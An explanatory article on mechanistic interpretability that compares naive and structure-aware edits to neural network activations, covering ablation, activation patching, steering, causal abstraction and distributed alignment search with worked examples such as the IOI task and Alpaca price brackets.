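# Naive and Structure-Aware Interventions on Neural Network Activations

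## Editing a network's internal activations

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Training sets the network's weights, often billions of them, but produces no description of how they work together, so researchers have to reconstruct it. Much of that work consists of interventions, in which a researcher runs the network on an input, changes some of the numbers it computes along the way, lets the rest of the computation run normally, and observes the effect on the output. Researchers choose naive edits without regard to how the network organises its information, and structure-aware edits based on a hypothesis about that organisation. Both kinds of edit apply the same few operations to the same parts of a network.

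### What there is to edit

Most current language models are transformers. Given the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of", a transformer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) mention in *PatchLens* that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct uses four tokens for "Colosseum". The network turns each token into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers that adjust them. An activation is what the network has computed at one point in this process, such as the vector at the last token of "Colosseum" after layer 20.

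Each layer has two parts. The first part, attention, consists of several parallel attention heads. At every position in the text, a head computes a weight for that position and each earlier one, then outputs a weighted mixture of information from them. The network makes its prediction at the final word, "of", so it needs attention heads to bring over anything it has worked out at "Colosseum". The second part, the MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, works on one position at a time. It multiplies that position's vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), attention mainly routes information between positions, and MLP layers often transform it and retrieve facts.

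Both parts add their results to the vector they started from. If $h_\ell$ stands for the activations after layer $\ell$, then, leaving out a normalisation step,

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

This running sum is the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it, so a later layer can remove an earlier contribution only by adding its negative. After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary. For this prompt, "Rome" should get the highest score.

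### Neurons, directions and superposition

A neuron is a single coordinate of an activation vector. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, give the example of a neuron that is active for pictures of cats and also for pictures of cars. Researchers therefore often work with directions. A direction is a line in the space of possible activations, and it can run at an angle to all the neuron axes. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, point out that a single neuron is the special case of a direction that coincides with an axis. A subspace is the same idea with several dimensions, such as a plane. A network has a distributed representation when one variable is spread over many neurons and each neuron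 serves several variables.

Why would training produce such an arrangement? One explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more features (properties of the input) than they have neurons, by giving the features overlapping directions. A case small enough to work out by hand has two neurons and three features, with directions 120 degrees apart:

$$w_1 = (1,\,0), \quad w_2 = \left(-\tfrac12,\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \quad w_3 = \left(-\tfrac12,\ -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

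To recover the features, the next layer takes the dot product of the activation with each direction and sets negative results to zero. If only the first feature is present, the activation is $w_1$ and the dot products are 1, −½ and −½, which become 1, 0 and 0, the correct values. If the first two features occur together, the activation is $w_1 + w_2$ and the dot products are ½, ½ and −1, so both features are recovered at half strength. The method works as long as features seldom occur together. However, the first neuron's activation rises with one feature and falls with the other two, so you can't tell from that neuron alone which features are present.

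Bereska and Gavves describe a toy model of this form in which training alone produces such arrangements when features are sparse. Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. It predicts polysemantic neurons, but Barez and colleagues note that these can also appear in networks with enough neurons to give each feature its own.

The directions that features take also depend on the type of activation. In an MLP layer, the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which somewhat encourages features to line up with individual neurons. No operation in the residual stream acts on each coordinate separately, so a feature there may point in any direction.

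### Reading information and using it

The easiest way to find out what an activation contains is to train a probe. A probe is usually a linear classifier that takes the activation as input and predicts some property, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. If the probe predicts accurately on new examples, the property can be decoded from the activation.

Being able to read a property from a network's activations with a probe does not show that the network uses that property. A network could copy one of its inputs into a neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero. A probe could read that neuron perfectly, but changing the neuron would not affect the output. Probes can also pick up unused information in trained networks, because information can linger from earlier processing or correlate with something else that the task does need. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) compared networks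 trained on tasks that required a linguistic property with networks trained on tasks that did not, and the probes performed about equally well on both.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found the mismatch in both directions within a single network. They trained an image transformer to count black shapes on a grid. The network makes its final prediction from a special summary position. A probe could read the count there with about 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but copying in the summary activation from an image with a different count changed the network's answer only in the last layers. At the shapes' own positions, probes recovered the count poorly in the middle layers, yet copying a shape's activation from a two-shape image onto the same shape in a one-shape image changed the answer from 1 to 2.

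Even when a network uses a variable, a probe may find a poor direction for editing it. In *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026), ordinary least-squares probes decoded their target, but interventions along their directions did not have the effects that changing the variable should have. Regularised probes, which penalise large weights, mostly passed this test, provided the experimenters set the penalty by testing interventions. A claim that a network uses a variable therefore needs evidence from an intervention.

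### Ablation, patching and steering

The activation $h$ that a researcher wants to edit may be the whole residual stream at one position, the output of one attention head, or a single neuron. There are three basic operations for editing it.

Ablation overwrites the activation with a constant:

$$h \leftarrow c.$$

Replacing an activation with a constant is meant to remove the information the activation held about the particular input. The constant is often zero or the activation's average over a dataset, and the choice between them affects the result.

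Activation patching needs two inputs, a base input $x_b$ and a source input $x_s$. The researcher runs the network on the base input but overwrites the activation with the value it had on the source input:

$$h(x_b) \leftarrow h(x_s).$$

Patching is also called an interchange intervention. To patch only along a direction $u$ of length 1, the researcher replaces the base activation $h(x_b)$ with $h(x_b) + \big(u\cdot h(x_s) - u\cdot h(x_b)\big)\,u$, which leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

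Steering adds a multiple of a fixed vector:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v.$$

The vector $v$ is often the difference between the average activations on two sets of inputs, such as polite and rude sentences, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the intervention.

In every case, the later layers run on the edited activation, and the researcher compares a measure of the output with and without the edit. A common measure is the logit difference, which is the score of the correct answer minus the score of a chosen wrong answer.

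*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the Colosseum prompt to show why ablation is the least precise of the three. The activations on that prompt reflect many facts at once, including that the text is English, that it concerns the Colosseum, and that it is a statement about location. Ablating a component disturbs the output if any of these mattered. With patching, the experimenter chooses which fact to vary, for example by using a source prompt in Italian to change the language but keep the landmark, or "The Louvre is in" to change the landmark but keep the language. However, patching can detect only components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. It misses a component that represents "the answer is a place" because that component has the same value on both.

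### One experiment, step by step

Lincroft and colleagues built a browser tool for non-experts around an experiment of this kind. The experiment uses the Eiffel Tower as the source and the Colosseum as the base, and it takes three runs of the network.

1. Run the source prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in". The network predicts "Paris". Save its activations.
2. Run the base prompt, "The Colosseum is in". The network predicts "Rome".
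3. Run the base prompt again, but at one layer and one position put in the saved activation from the source run. Let the remaining layers compute as usual.

In their demonstration, the saved activation comes from the token "Tower" at layer 20. Patching it into the Colosseum prompt at the same layer changes the prediction from "Rome" to "Paris". The prompt still contains the word "Colosseum", and the prediction at the end of the sentence could only have changed because attention heads in later layers moved the new information from the edited position. The activation at "Tower" was therefore sufficient, in this context, to produce the answer "Paris". The patch replaced the whole vector at once, so it does not show how the vector encodes the landmark.

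Researchers usually repeat a patch across layers, positions and components to see where it works. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, did this with a network that classifies sounds. They patched activations from a vacuum cleaner recording into the network's run on a rain recording. Replacing the output of the first MLP layer raised the "vacuum cleaner" logit from 0.002 to 7.753 and changed the prediction. Patching either of the next two MLP layers alone also changed the prediction.

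### Causal variables and mechanisms

Patching activations at many locations shows where information matters. To explain what the network does with that information, researchers propose causal variables, which are quantities they think the network computes and uses. The mechanism consists of these variables and the steps that produce each one from the others.

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) illustrate this in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* with a network that adds three numbers, $x + y + z$. One hypothesis is that the network first computes $S = x + y$, stores it at some location, and then adds $z$. To test this, we patch the proposed location, using (1, 2, 3) as the base input and (4, 5, 6) as the source. Under the hypothesis, the patch sets $S$ to 4 + 5 = 9, so the network should output 9 + 3 = 12. An output of 15, the full source sum, would mean that the location also carried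 $z$, and an output of 6 would mean that the patch had no effect. One correct prediction could be luck, so the hypothesis has to hold for all pairs of inputs, or in practice for a large sample.

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) later formalises the same idea in general terms. A causal model assigns each variable a function that computes its value from the others, and an ordinary intervention replaces that function with a constant. This is difficult to apply to neural networks because several variables may share the same neurons, so fixing the neurons for one variable also disturbs the others.

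### Indirect object identification

Much of the research on these methods uses one small language task, called indirect object identification (IOI). In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, rather than "John", the subject.

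Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small gave the indirect object a higher score than the subject 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. Wang and colleagues proposed that the model follows a simple procedure in which it finds the names in the sentence, discards the one that occurs twice, and outputs the other. They attributed most of this behavior to 26 attention heads. Some of these detect the repeated name, others steer attention away from it, and a last group copies the remaining name to the output.

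IOI suits patching because the answer is one token and the sentence is easy to vary. With the Mary and John sentence as the base, a source that begins "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave" keeps Mary as the answer but moves her name from first position to second. A source that begins "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave" keeps the answer in first position but changes it to John. An experimenter can thus separate two candidate variables, the name's identity and its position. Researchers still use the task, for example in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), partly because they can compare new findings with the circuit that Wang and colleagues described.

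### When nothing changes

A patch that turns "Rome" into "Paris" is informative, but one that leaves "Rome" in place is harder to interpret and does not necessarily rule out the mechanism being tested. The relevant information may have been somewhere else, which is the usual reading and the one Lincroft and colleagues give, but there are other possible explanations. In Huang and Chang's counting network, patching the summary position in the middle layers changed nothing, even though the final answer comes from that position. They tentatively suggest that the patch came too early, because attention heads were still writing the count into that position. Patching the shapes in the last layers also did nothing, perhaps because the network had already collected what it needed from them. Barez and colleagues add that a network may hold the same information twice, or have a second route to the same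 answer, in which case removing one copy leaves the behaviour intact.

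## What makes an edit naive or structure-aware

A patch that changes nothing may just have been the wrong edit for that network. Every edit involves four choices, even if the researcher never thinks about them:

- in which coordinates to edit, such as a neuron, a direction, a subspace or a whole vector;
- what value to write in;
- which other components to edit at the same time;
- along which downstream paths to let the change travel.

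Suppose a researcher wants to edit one attention head in the sentence about Mary and John to change only whether the answer is the first name or the second. The researcher can overwrite the head's whole output or one direction in it. The new value could be zero, an average, or the value from a sentence with the names in reverse order. The researcher can edit this head alone or together with other heads that have the same function. The researcher can also let every later layer respond, or hold some later components at their original activations so that the change reaches the output by only one route.

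An edit is structure-aware to the extent that a testable hypothesis about the network determines these choices, and naive to the extent that convenience does, for example because neurons are already numbered or because zero is an easy value to write. These are working definitions, since the field has no agreed formal ones. Its other vocabulary is also unsettled. Heimersheim and Nanda list "causal tracing", "resample ablation" and "causal mediation analysis" as other names for activation patching. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out that even "mechanism", "feature" and "circuit" refer to different quantities and kinds of intervention from one paper to the next.

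### Other components and downstream paths

Researchers often leave the last two choices at their defaults, which are to edit one component and let everything after it recompute. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) shows that two different explanations can predict the same result in every experiment of this kind. For example, suppose component A feeds component B, B normally copies A, and both equal 0 on the base input. One explanation is that the output equals A + B, and another is that it equals A + B + A(B − A).

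| Edit | A, B | Output if A + B | Output if A + B + A(B − A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set A to 1, let B recompute | 1, 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Set B to 1 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Set A to 1, hold B at 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Set A to 1 and B to 2 | 1, 2 | 3 | 4 |

The extra term is zero whenever A keeps its original value or B copies A, so editing one component at a time can't reveal it. Revealing it requires holding B fixed while A changes, or setting both.

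In trained networks, single edits can reveal some of an interaction of this kind. Kadu and colleagues found that they did so at least partly in all 185 runs on three language models. But in 171 of those runs, the interaction showed up more than ten times as strongly, in mean square, when they edited both components. The default can still be right. In the IOI circuit, they changed one of the heads that steer attention away from the repeated name and measured how much this altered a later name-copying head's effect on the output. In the median run, that effect shifted by only 2.62% of its typical size, so for that pair, a measurement on one head stayed nearly accurate when the other was changed.

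### Hard cases

Editing a single neuron is the right edit if one neuron carries the variable. A researcher can test this by checking that the neuron follows the variable across inputs and that patching other neurons does not change the variable. Without such evidence, the choice of a single neuron is an assumption. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, give the example of a 2023 study that ablated individual neurons in GPT-2 XL and assumed that single neurons were the appropriate causal units. An edit to a neuron picked for convenience is naive even if the choice happens to be right, because the label depends on the grounds for the edit, not on whether it succeeds.

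By the same reasoning, a structure-aware edit can fail. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) reports edits to internal representations of sentences for two tasks, making sentences passive and changing verb tense. Edits based on grammatical structure achieved high accuracy, and edits based only on word order achieved low accuracy. The paper calls the first kind "structure-sensitive" and the second "non-structure-sensitive", but both are structure-aware in the sense used here, because word order is also a hypothesis about how a network might organise a sentence. The experiment counted against that hypothesis.

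Suppose instead that a researcher patches the entire residual stream at one layer, at every position. All later layers then run exactly as they did on the source input, so the output matches the source output whatever the mechanism is. This edit never puts the network into an unfamiliar state, but it is uninformative. Replacing the whole vector at one position, as in the Colosseum experiment, shows where the network carries an important state, but *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) notes that it does not show which feature of that state matters. So whether a whole-vector patch is naive depends on the claim. It can test whether information about the landmark passes through the token "Tower" at layer 20, but it is naive as a test of whether the network stores the landmark along a particular direction, because the edit makes no use of that direction.

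Learned subspaces are the hardest to classify. Distributed alignment search (DAS) adjusts a subspace until patching it produces the outputs that a proposed explanation predicts. The edit is structure-aware if the researcher expects the network to store the explanation's variable in a particular way and tests that expectation separately. But a researcher can also start with no view about the encoding and accept whatever subspace gives the right outputs. The optimiser then chooses the coordinates, and the explanation specifies only the outputs the edit should produce. As Lin and Liu note, this assumes that the search finds genuine correspondences and not statistical artefacts. The subspace fits the behaviour, so it isn't arbitrary, but that fit is the only evidence for it until it passes a test that the search did not optimise for.

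### Woodward's account of an intervention

Philosophers and statisticians worked on a similar problem long before anyone edited language models. They wanted to know when changing X and watching Y shows that X causes Y. The encyclopedia article *Causation and Manipulability* sets out the answer of the philosopher James Woodward, who requires four things of an intervention I on X:

1. I alone determines the value of X, overriding its usual causes.
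2. I does not affect Y by a route that bypasses X.
3. Nothing that causes I also affects Y by a route that bypasses X.
4. I leaves all other causes of Y unchanged, except those that lie on the path from I through X to Y.

A placebo effect breaks condition 2. Patients who receive a drug may recover because they expect to, even if the drug does nothing. An experimenter who sets a barometer's dial according to the air pressure breaks condition 3, because the dial will then predict storms without causing them.

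In a neural network, I is the edit, X is a causal variable such as the landmark's city, and Y is the output. Ablation and patching can meet condition 1 because they overwrite what the network computed. Steering does not, because the result still depends on the original activation. Condition 3 is usually easy to meet, although a researcher would break it by applying stronger edits to inputs for which the network already gave the new answer a higher probability. Conditions 2 and 4 are harder to meet because a researcher can edit only activations, and the activations that encode the city may also encode other things that affect the output.

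### Hard and soft interventions

A hard intervention, the ordinary kind, replaces a variable's function with a constant. A soft intervention replaces it with a different function. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) illustrates both on a small network. Setting a neuron to zero is a hard intervention, and replacing the computation of a group of neurons with a simpler linear formula is a soft one.

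Both operations discard the old function entirely, so they fail when variables share neurons. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger et al.) therefore defines a broader class, "interventionals", which can build the new function from the old one. For example, patching along a direction $u$ replaces only the part of the base activation along $u$. This may change every neuron's value. But if we rotate the coordinates so that $u$ becomes the first axis, the same edit only sets the first coordinate to its source value, which is an ordinary hard intervention. With the right coordinates, we can treat a variable spread across neurons as a single coordinate.

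### Fat-handed interventions

A fat-handed intervention changes its target and also something else that affects the outcome. This can happen in the network with two neurons and three features. Suppose only the second feature is present, so the activation is $(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$, and a researcher tries to switch on the first feature by setting the first neuron to 1. The next layer then recovers the first feature at full strength, but its estimate of the second drops from 1 to ¼.

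Adding the first feature's direction $w_1$ instead gives readings of ½ and ½. This edit is also fat-handed, but it produces the exact activation the network has when both features occur together, so the interference also occurs in normal operation. *Neural FOXP2* (2026), which steers language models to improve their use of a particular language, acknowledges that when representations overlap, any linear edit can affect several functions, even if it changes only a few learned features. It therefore claims a causal effect under its own editing procedure, but does not claim to have isolated a single factor.

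### Ambiguous manipulations

An intervention can also go wrong because its target has no definite meaning. Spirtes and Scheines (2004), in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, use cholesterol as their example. Researchers discover that total cholesterol predicts heart disease and recommend lowering it, unaware that there are two kinds, LDL, which causes heart disease, and HDL, which prevents it. Spirtes and Scheines give these made-up probabilities:

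| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Probability of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.4 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.1 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.8 |
| High | High | High | 0.3 |

If we set total cholesterol to medium, the probability of heart disease becomes 0.1 or 0.8, depending on how we do it. A randomised trial of one drug would produce a single number, with no sign that another drug with the same effect on total cholesterol could give the opposite result.

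Grouping two quantities into one is sometimes valid. In a second version of the example, the risk of heart disease is 0.3 for either way of reaching the medium level, so setting the total has a definite effect on heart disease. It still has no definite effect on another disease that depends on HDL alone. *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018) states the general requirement that low-level variables be grouped only if they "work the same way" under the interventions the modeller allows. *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (2021) proposes that modellers state how they would carry out each high-level intervention, for instance by allowing only diets with comparable effects on HDL and LDL. *Phenomenological Causality* (2022) gives a more pessimistic view, arguing that the effects of changing everyday large-scale variables often depend heavily on how the change is made.

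"Set this concept to X" is ambiguous in the same way when many activations count as X. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a small network that decides whether two pairs of objects match in being the same or different. For the first pair, with inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$, two neurons compute

$$H_1 = \max(0,\ x_1 - x_2), \qquad H_2 = \max(0,\ x_2 - x_1).$$

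The proposed variable, "the first pair is the same", counts as true when $H_1 = H_2$. Real inputs whose first pair matches always give (0, 0), but (5, 5) also satisfies the definition. The next layer uses only the sum of the two neurons, so (5, 5) has the same effect as (10, 0), which occurs when the pair differs. A researcher who set the variable to "same" by writing in (5, 5) would therefore get the behaviour for "different". That paper's definition of abstraction avoids this by restricting edits to values that arise from real inputs.

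That restriction leaves some ambiguity. Patching from "The Eiffel Tower is in" or from "The Louvre is in" sets the city to Paris, and either patch should change the answer to a question about the city. If the prompt asked for the year of construction instead, the two patches could well give different answers, because each also copies in its own landmark.

### Is any edit illegitimate?

Overwriting any number in a network has a definite effect that a researcher can measure exactly, so one could object that no edit is improper. An edit that reliably works may be enough for someone who only wants to control the output, but inferring the network's mechanism from it can lead to a wrong conclusion. If adding more of a vector makes a model's replies more polite, Joshi and colleagues accept that the vector gives control over politeness. It does not follow that the model computes a politeness variable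 along that direction, because the vector may mix several concepts and other vectors may work equally well.

The same edit can also support one claim and mislead about another. Grant and colleagues call the harm from unnatural activations "inherently claim dependent". For example, if the next layer adds two neurons together, an edit that raises one by 3 and lowers the other by 3 leaves the sum unchanged. The edit is harmless to claims about the sum, but it can mislead about what each neuron contributes, because both contributions have changed. Asiaee makes a related point about tests that swap randomly chosen variables between inputs. Swapping each variable with probability 0.1 tests whether an explanation holds under mild changes, while raising the probability to 0.5 tests a much more demanding claim about the same explanation and network.

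Lin and Liu want researchers to state the assumptions that connect an edit to a causal conclusion, test at least one, and explain what would change if it failed. For patching, one such assumption is that the edit does not activate a parallel pathway. None of the ten papers they audited, including the original study of the IOI circuit, had a section devoted to these assumptions. They chose the papers deliberately, so the count does not measure how common the omission is.

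## Why edits to single neurons can miss a variable spread across many

If a researcher patches the neuron most likely to hold a variable and the output does not change as expected, the network may still compute that variable. The result counts against the variable only if each variable has its own neurons and shares them with no other. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, call methods that rely on this premise "localist" and see no reason to accept it in advance. If two variables share their neurons, each neuron holds a mixture of both, and patching one neuron copies only part of each variable.

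### A network with two neurons

Geiger and colleagues demonstrate the mistake on a network that can be worked through by hand. It takes two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 1 for true or 0 for false, and should output true only if both are true. Its two hidden neurons compute

$$h_1 = x_1\cos 20^\circ - x_2\sin 20^\circ, \qquad h_2 = x_1\sin 20^\circ + x_2\cos 20^\circ,$$

and the output is true if $h_1 + h_2 - 1.8$ is above 0. This gives the right answer for all four inputs.

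The obvious explanation is that the network stores $x_1$ and $x_2$ separately and outputs true when both are true. Suppose a researcher assumes that $h_1$ stores $x_1$ and tests this with (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. If the assumption is right, patching $h_1$ should change the stored value of $x_1$ to true, which should make the output true.

| Activation | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_1 + h_2 - 1.8$ | Output |
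|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (0, 1) | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | false |
| Source (1, 1) | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | true |
| Base with $h_1$ from the source | 0.60 | 0.94 | −0.26 | false |
| Base with $h_2$ from the source | −0.34 | 1.28 | −0.86 | false |

Neither neuron passes. But the hidden layer has only rotated the inputs by 20 degrees, and rotating back recovers them exactly:

$$y_1 = h_1\cos 20^\circ + h_2\sin 20^\circ = x_1, \qquad y_2 = -h_1\sin 20^\circ + h_2\cos 20^\circ = x_2.$$

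In these coordinates the base activation is (0, 1) and the source activation is (1, 1). The first coordinate encodes $x_1$ and lies along a line 20 degrees from the axis of the first neuron. Copying this coordinate from the source into the base gives (1, 1), which rotates forward to $h_1 = 0.60$ and $h_2 = 1.28$. The total is now 0.08 and the output is true, as the explanation predicts.

The choice of test inputs matters here too. Patching $h_1$ gives the predicted output for fifteen of the sixteen possible pairs of base and source. The pair above is the only exception, so a researcher who tried just a few pairs could easily have accepted the wrong neuron. Fifteen out of sixteen is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the explanation predicts false for twelve pairs, and an edit that always produced false would get those right. Patching $y_1$ gives the predicted output for all sixteen.

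### Distributed alignment search

Nobody knows the right rotation for a trained network beforehand, so distributed alignment search (DAS), introduced by Geiger and colleagues, learns one. The researcher supplies an explanation with a variable to test, an activation that may contain that variable, and a number of dimensions $k$.

1. Run the network on a base input and a source input, and save the chosen activation from each run.
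2. Multiply both activations by an orthogonal matrix $R$, which rotates them without changing any lengths or angles.
3. Replace the first $k$ coordinates of the rotated base activation with those of the rotated source activation.
4. Rotate the result back and let the rest of the network run on it.
5. Work out the counterfactual label, which is the output the explanation gives for the base input when the variable has its value from the source input.
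6. Adjust $R$ by gradient descent so that the network becomes more likely to produce this label, then repeat with other pairs. The network's own weights stay fixed.

If $D$ is the matrix that keeps the first $k$ coordinates and sets the others to zero, the edit is

$$h(x_b) \leftarrow R^{-1}\big[(I - D)\,R\,h(x_b) + D\,R\,h(x_s)\big].$$

With $k = 1$ this is the same as patching along a single direction. To test two variables together, the researcher gives each one its own block of coordinates and its own source input.

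The score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of patches after which the network's output matches the counterfactual label. An IIA of 100% over all possible inputs means the explanation describes exactly how the network responds to these edits. The lower end of the scale depends on the task, and with two equally common answers, an edit unrelated to the variable may still score about 50%.

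### Equality and entailment

Geiger and colleagues first applied DAS to a small network that takes two pairs of objects and outputs true if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. For example, it outputs true for (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D), and false for (A, B, C, C). The proposed explanation is that the network computes two variables, "the left pair matches" and "the right pair matches", and then compares them.

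In the first layer, the best DAS alignment reached 100% IIA, while two neuron-based methods did much worse. Searching through groups of adjacent neurons reached 60%, and rounding the learned rotation to the nearest arrangement that keeps every neuron intact reached 73%. Rounding may have done better because the search covered only adjacent neurons, so neither figure is a firm upper limit for neuron-based methods. DAS itself reached only 67% in the second layer and 53% in the third, so a researcher who looked only at those layers would have missed the variables even with the right kind of edit.

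The other experiment used BERT, a language model from 2018, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The two sentences differ in a single word. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" entails the same sentence with "car", because a taxi is a car. Negation reverses the direction of entailment, so "not playing sitars" does not entail "not playing instruments". The explanation again has two variables: whether the sentences contain a negation and whether the first word entails the second. DAS reached 100% at layer 9 of 12, while the nearest neuron alignment stayed at 51%, about chance. (The paper also lists scores for a neuron search on this task, but they are identical to those for the equality task and may be a copying error.) All these scores come from the pairs used to train the rotations.

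The two networks both had perfect scores but worked differently. Geiger and colleagues held each learned rotation fixed and trained a second one inside the subspace, looking for a part that carried only one of the two items being compared. In BERT they found one, with an IIA of up to 98% for the identity of the first word. The subspace held the two words separately, not the relation "taxi entails car" that it had seemed to hold. The original patch could not have revealed this, because copying both words from the source also carries over any relation that later layers compute from them. In the equality network, the same test scored 51%. By the first layer, that network had already replaced the two objects with whether they matched, so the subspace could not be split into one part for each object.

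### Price brackets in Alpaca

DAS requires the researcher to guess $k$. For an activation with 1,024 coordinates, a complete search would take 1,024 training runs. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, removed the guess with a version called Boundless DAS, which learns the size of the subspace along with the rotation. It gives each rotated coordinate $i$ a weight

$$m_i = \sigma\!\left(\frac{i - b_1}{\beta}\right)\sigma\!\left(\frac{b_2 - i}{\beta}\right),$$

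where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and $b_1$ and $b_2$ are learned boundaries. The weight is close to 1 between the boundaries and close to 0 outside them. During training the edit mixes base and source values in proportion to these weights. As $\beta$ shrinks, the weights approach 0 or 1, and the mixture turns into an ordinary swap.

Wu and colleagues used the method on Alpaca, a 2023 model with 7 billion parameters that follows written instructions. The prompt gave a price range and an amount, and asked for "yes" if the amount fell inside the range and "no" otherwise. Alpaca was right 85% of the time. They compared four explanations of how it did the task, each describing a procedure that would solve the task perfectly, and used random rotations to measure how well an uninformed edit scores.

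| Variables in the explanation | Highest IIA | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Is the amount above the lower limit? | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Is it above the lower limit? Is it below the upper limit? | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| The midpoint of the range | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| The range as a single item | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

The evidence clearly favours the two explanations with limit checks. They are also compatible, since the second only adds a variable to the first. The score can be 0.90 even though the model's accuracy is 0.85, because a patch sometimes corrects an answer the model would have got wrong.

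A rotation with 16.8 million adjustable numbers could fit its training pairs by accident, so results under new conditions are more convincing. A rotation trained on the range from $5.49 to $8.49 scored 0.94 there and 0.95 on the range from $2.51 to $5.51, which was not in its training data. The rotation for both limits scored 0.83 when the researchers put irrelevant sentences before the instruction, and also when the model had to answer "True" or "False".

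Wu and colleagues also ran the search on an untrained model of the same design. Some alignments there reached 69%, only slightly above the 66% that always giving the most frequent label would reach, and these alignments dropped to 0% under the new conditions. Geiger and colleagues had found similarly, in their equality task, that DAS could not raise IIA on small untrained networks but could when the hidden layer was far larger than the input, because a large random network has more accidental structure for DAS to use. Even in a trained network, DAS can find a pathway that the network does not normally use.

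Wu and colleagues point out that a failed distributed alignment search (DAS) does not prove that the variable is absent. The network might encode it in a way that no rotation can isolate, and researchers can test only the explanations they think of. This is a weaker form of the problem with single-neuron edits, because DAS requires variables to occupy separate flat subspaces but not separate neurons.

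In the successful Alpaca runs, each variable took up 5–10% of the rotated coordinates, or roughly 200 to 400 of the 4,096. Fewer coordinates might also have worked, but the learned subspaces were much larger than a single neuron or direction.

### When one direction is not enough

An edit along a single direction avoids the problem with neurons, but it can miss a variable for much the same reason if the variable has several dimensions. Suppose a variable has three possible values and a network encodes them as three points in a plane, 120 degrees apart:

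$$\text{A} = (1,\,0), \quad \text{B} = \left(-\tfrac12,\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \quad \text{C} = \left(-\tfrac12,\ -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

Patching the first coordinate from a source with value C into a base with value B changes nothing, because that coordinate is −½ for both points. Patching it from a source with value B into a base with value A produces (−½, 0), which is equally close to B and C. Patching both coordinates produces the source's point for every pair.

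Single-neuron edits can also miss a variable that the network stores in more than one place. Suppose a network stores a yes-or-no variable as 1 or 0 in both $a$ and $b$, and answers "yes" if $a + b$ is above 0.5. When the variable is 1, setting either $a$ or $b$ to zero leaves a total of 1, so the answer stays "yes". A researcher who tests them one at a time will conclude that neither matters, although setting both to zero changes the answer. If $a$ and $b$ are coordinates of the same activation, a patch along the diagonal between their axes changes both copies together, so one direction is enough. If they belong to different token positions, no direction within either activation includes both.

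One way to deal with leftover information is to keep removing directions until none is left. Iterative nullspace projection, which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Null It Out*, trains a linear classifier to predict a property and then deletes the direction $w$ that the classifier relies on:

$$h \leftarrow h - \frac{w\cdot h}{w\cdot w}\,w.$$

It then trains a new classifier on what remains, deletes that classifier's direction, and repeats these steps until no linear classifier does better than guessing the most common label.

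Ravfogel and colleagues tried to remove gender associations from word vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers that each represent a word. Before removal, a linear classifier separated male-associated from female-associated words with 100% accuracy. After 35 rounds of removal, linear accuracy fell to 49.3%. A small non-linear classifier still reached 85.0%, so the vectors retained gender information that linear classifiers could not detect. The team concluded that gender occupied "dozens to hundreds" of directions.

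The number of rounds was a poor measure of the number of dimensions. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compared the 35 rounds with a single projection, chosen from the difference between the two groups' averages. The single projection protected about as well against linear classifiers and disturbed the remaining vectors less.

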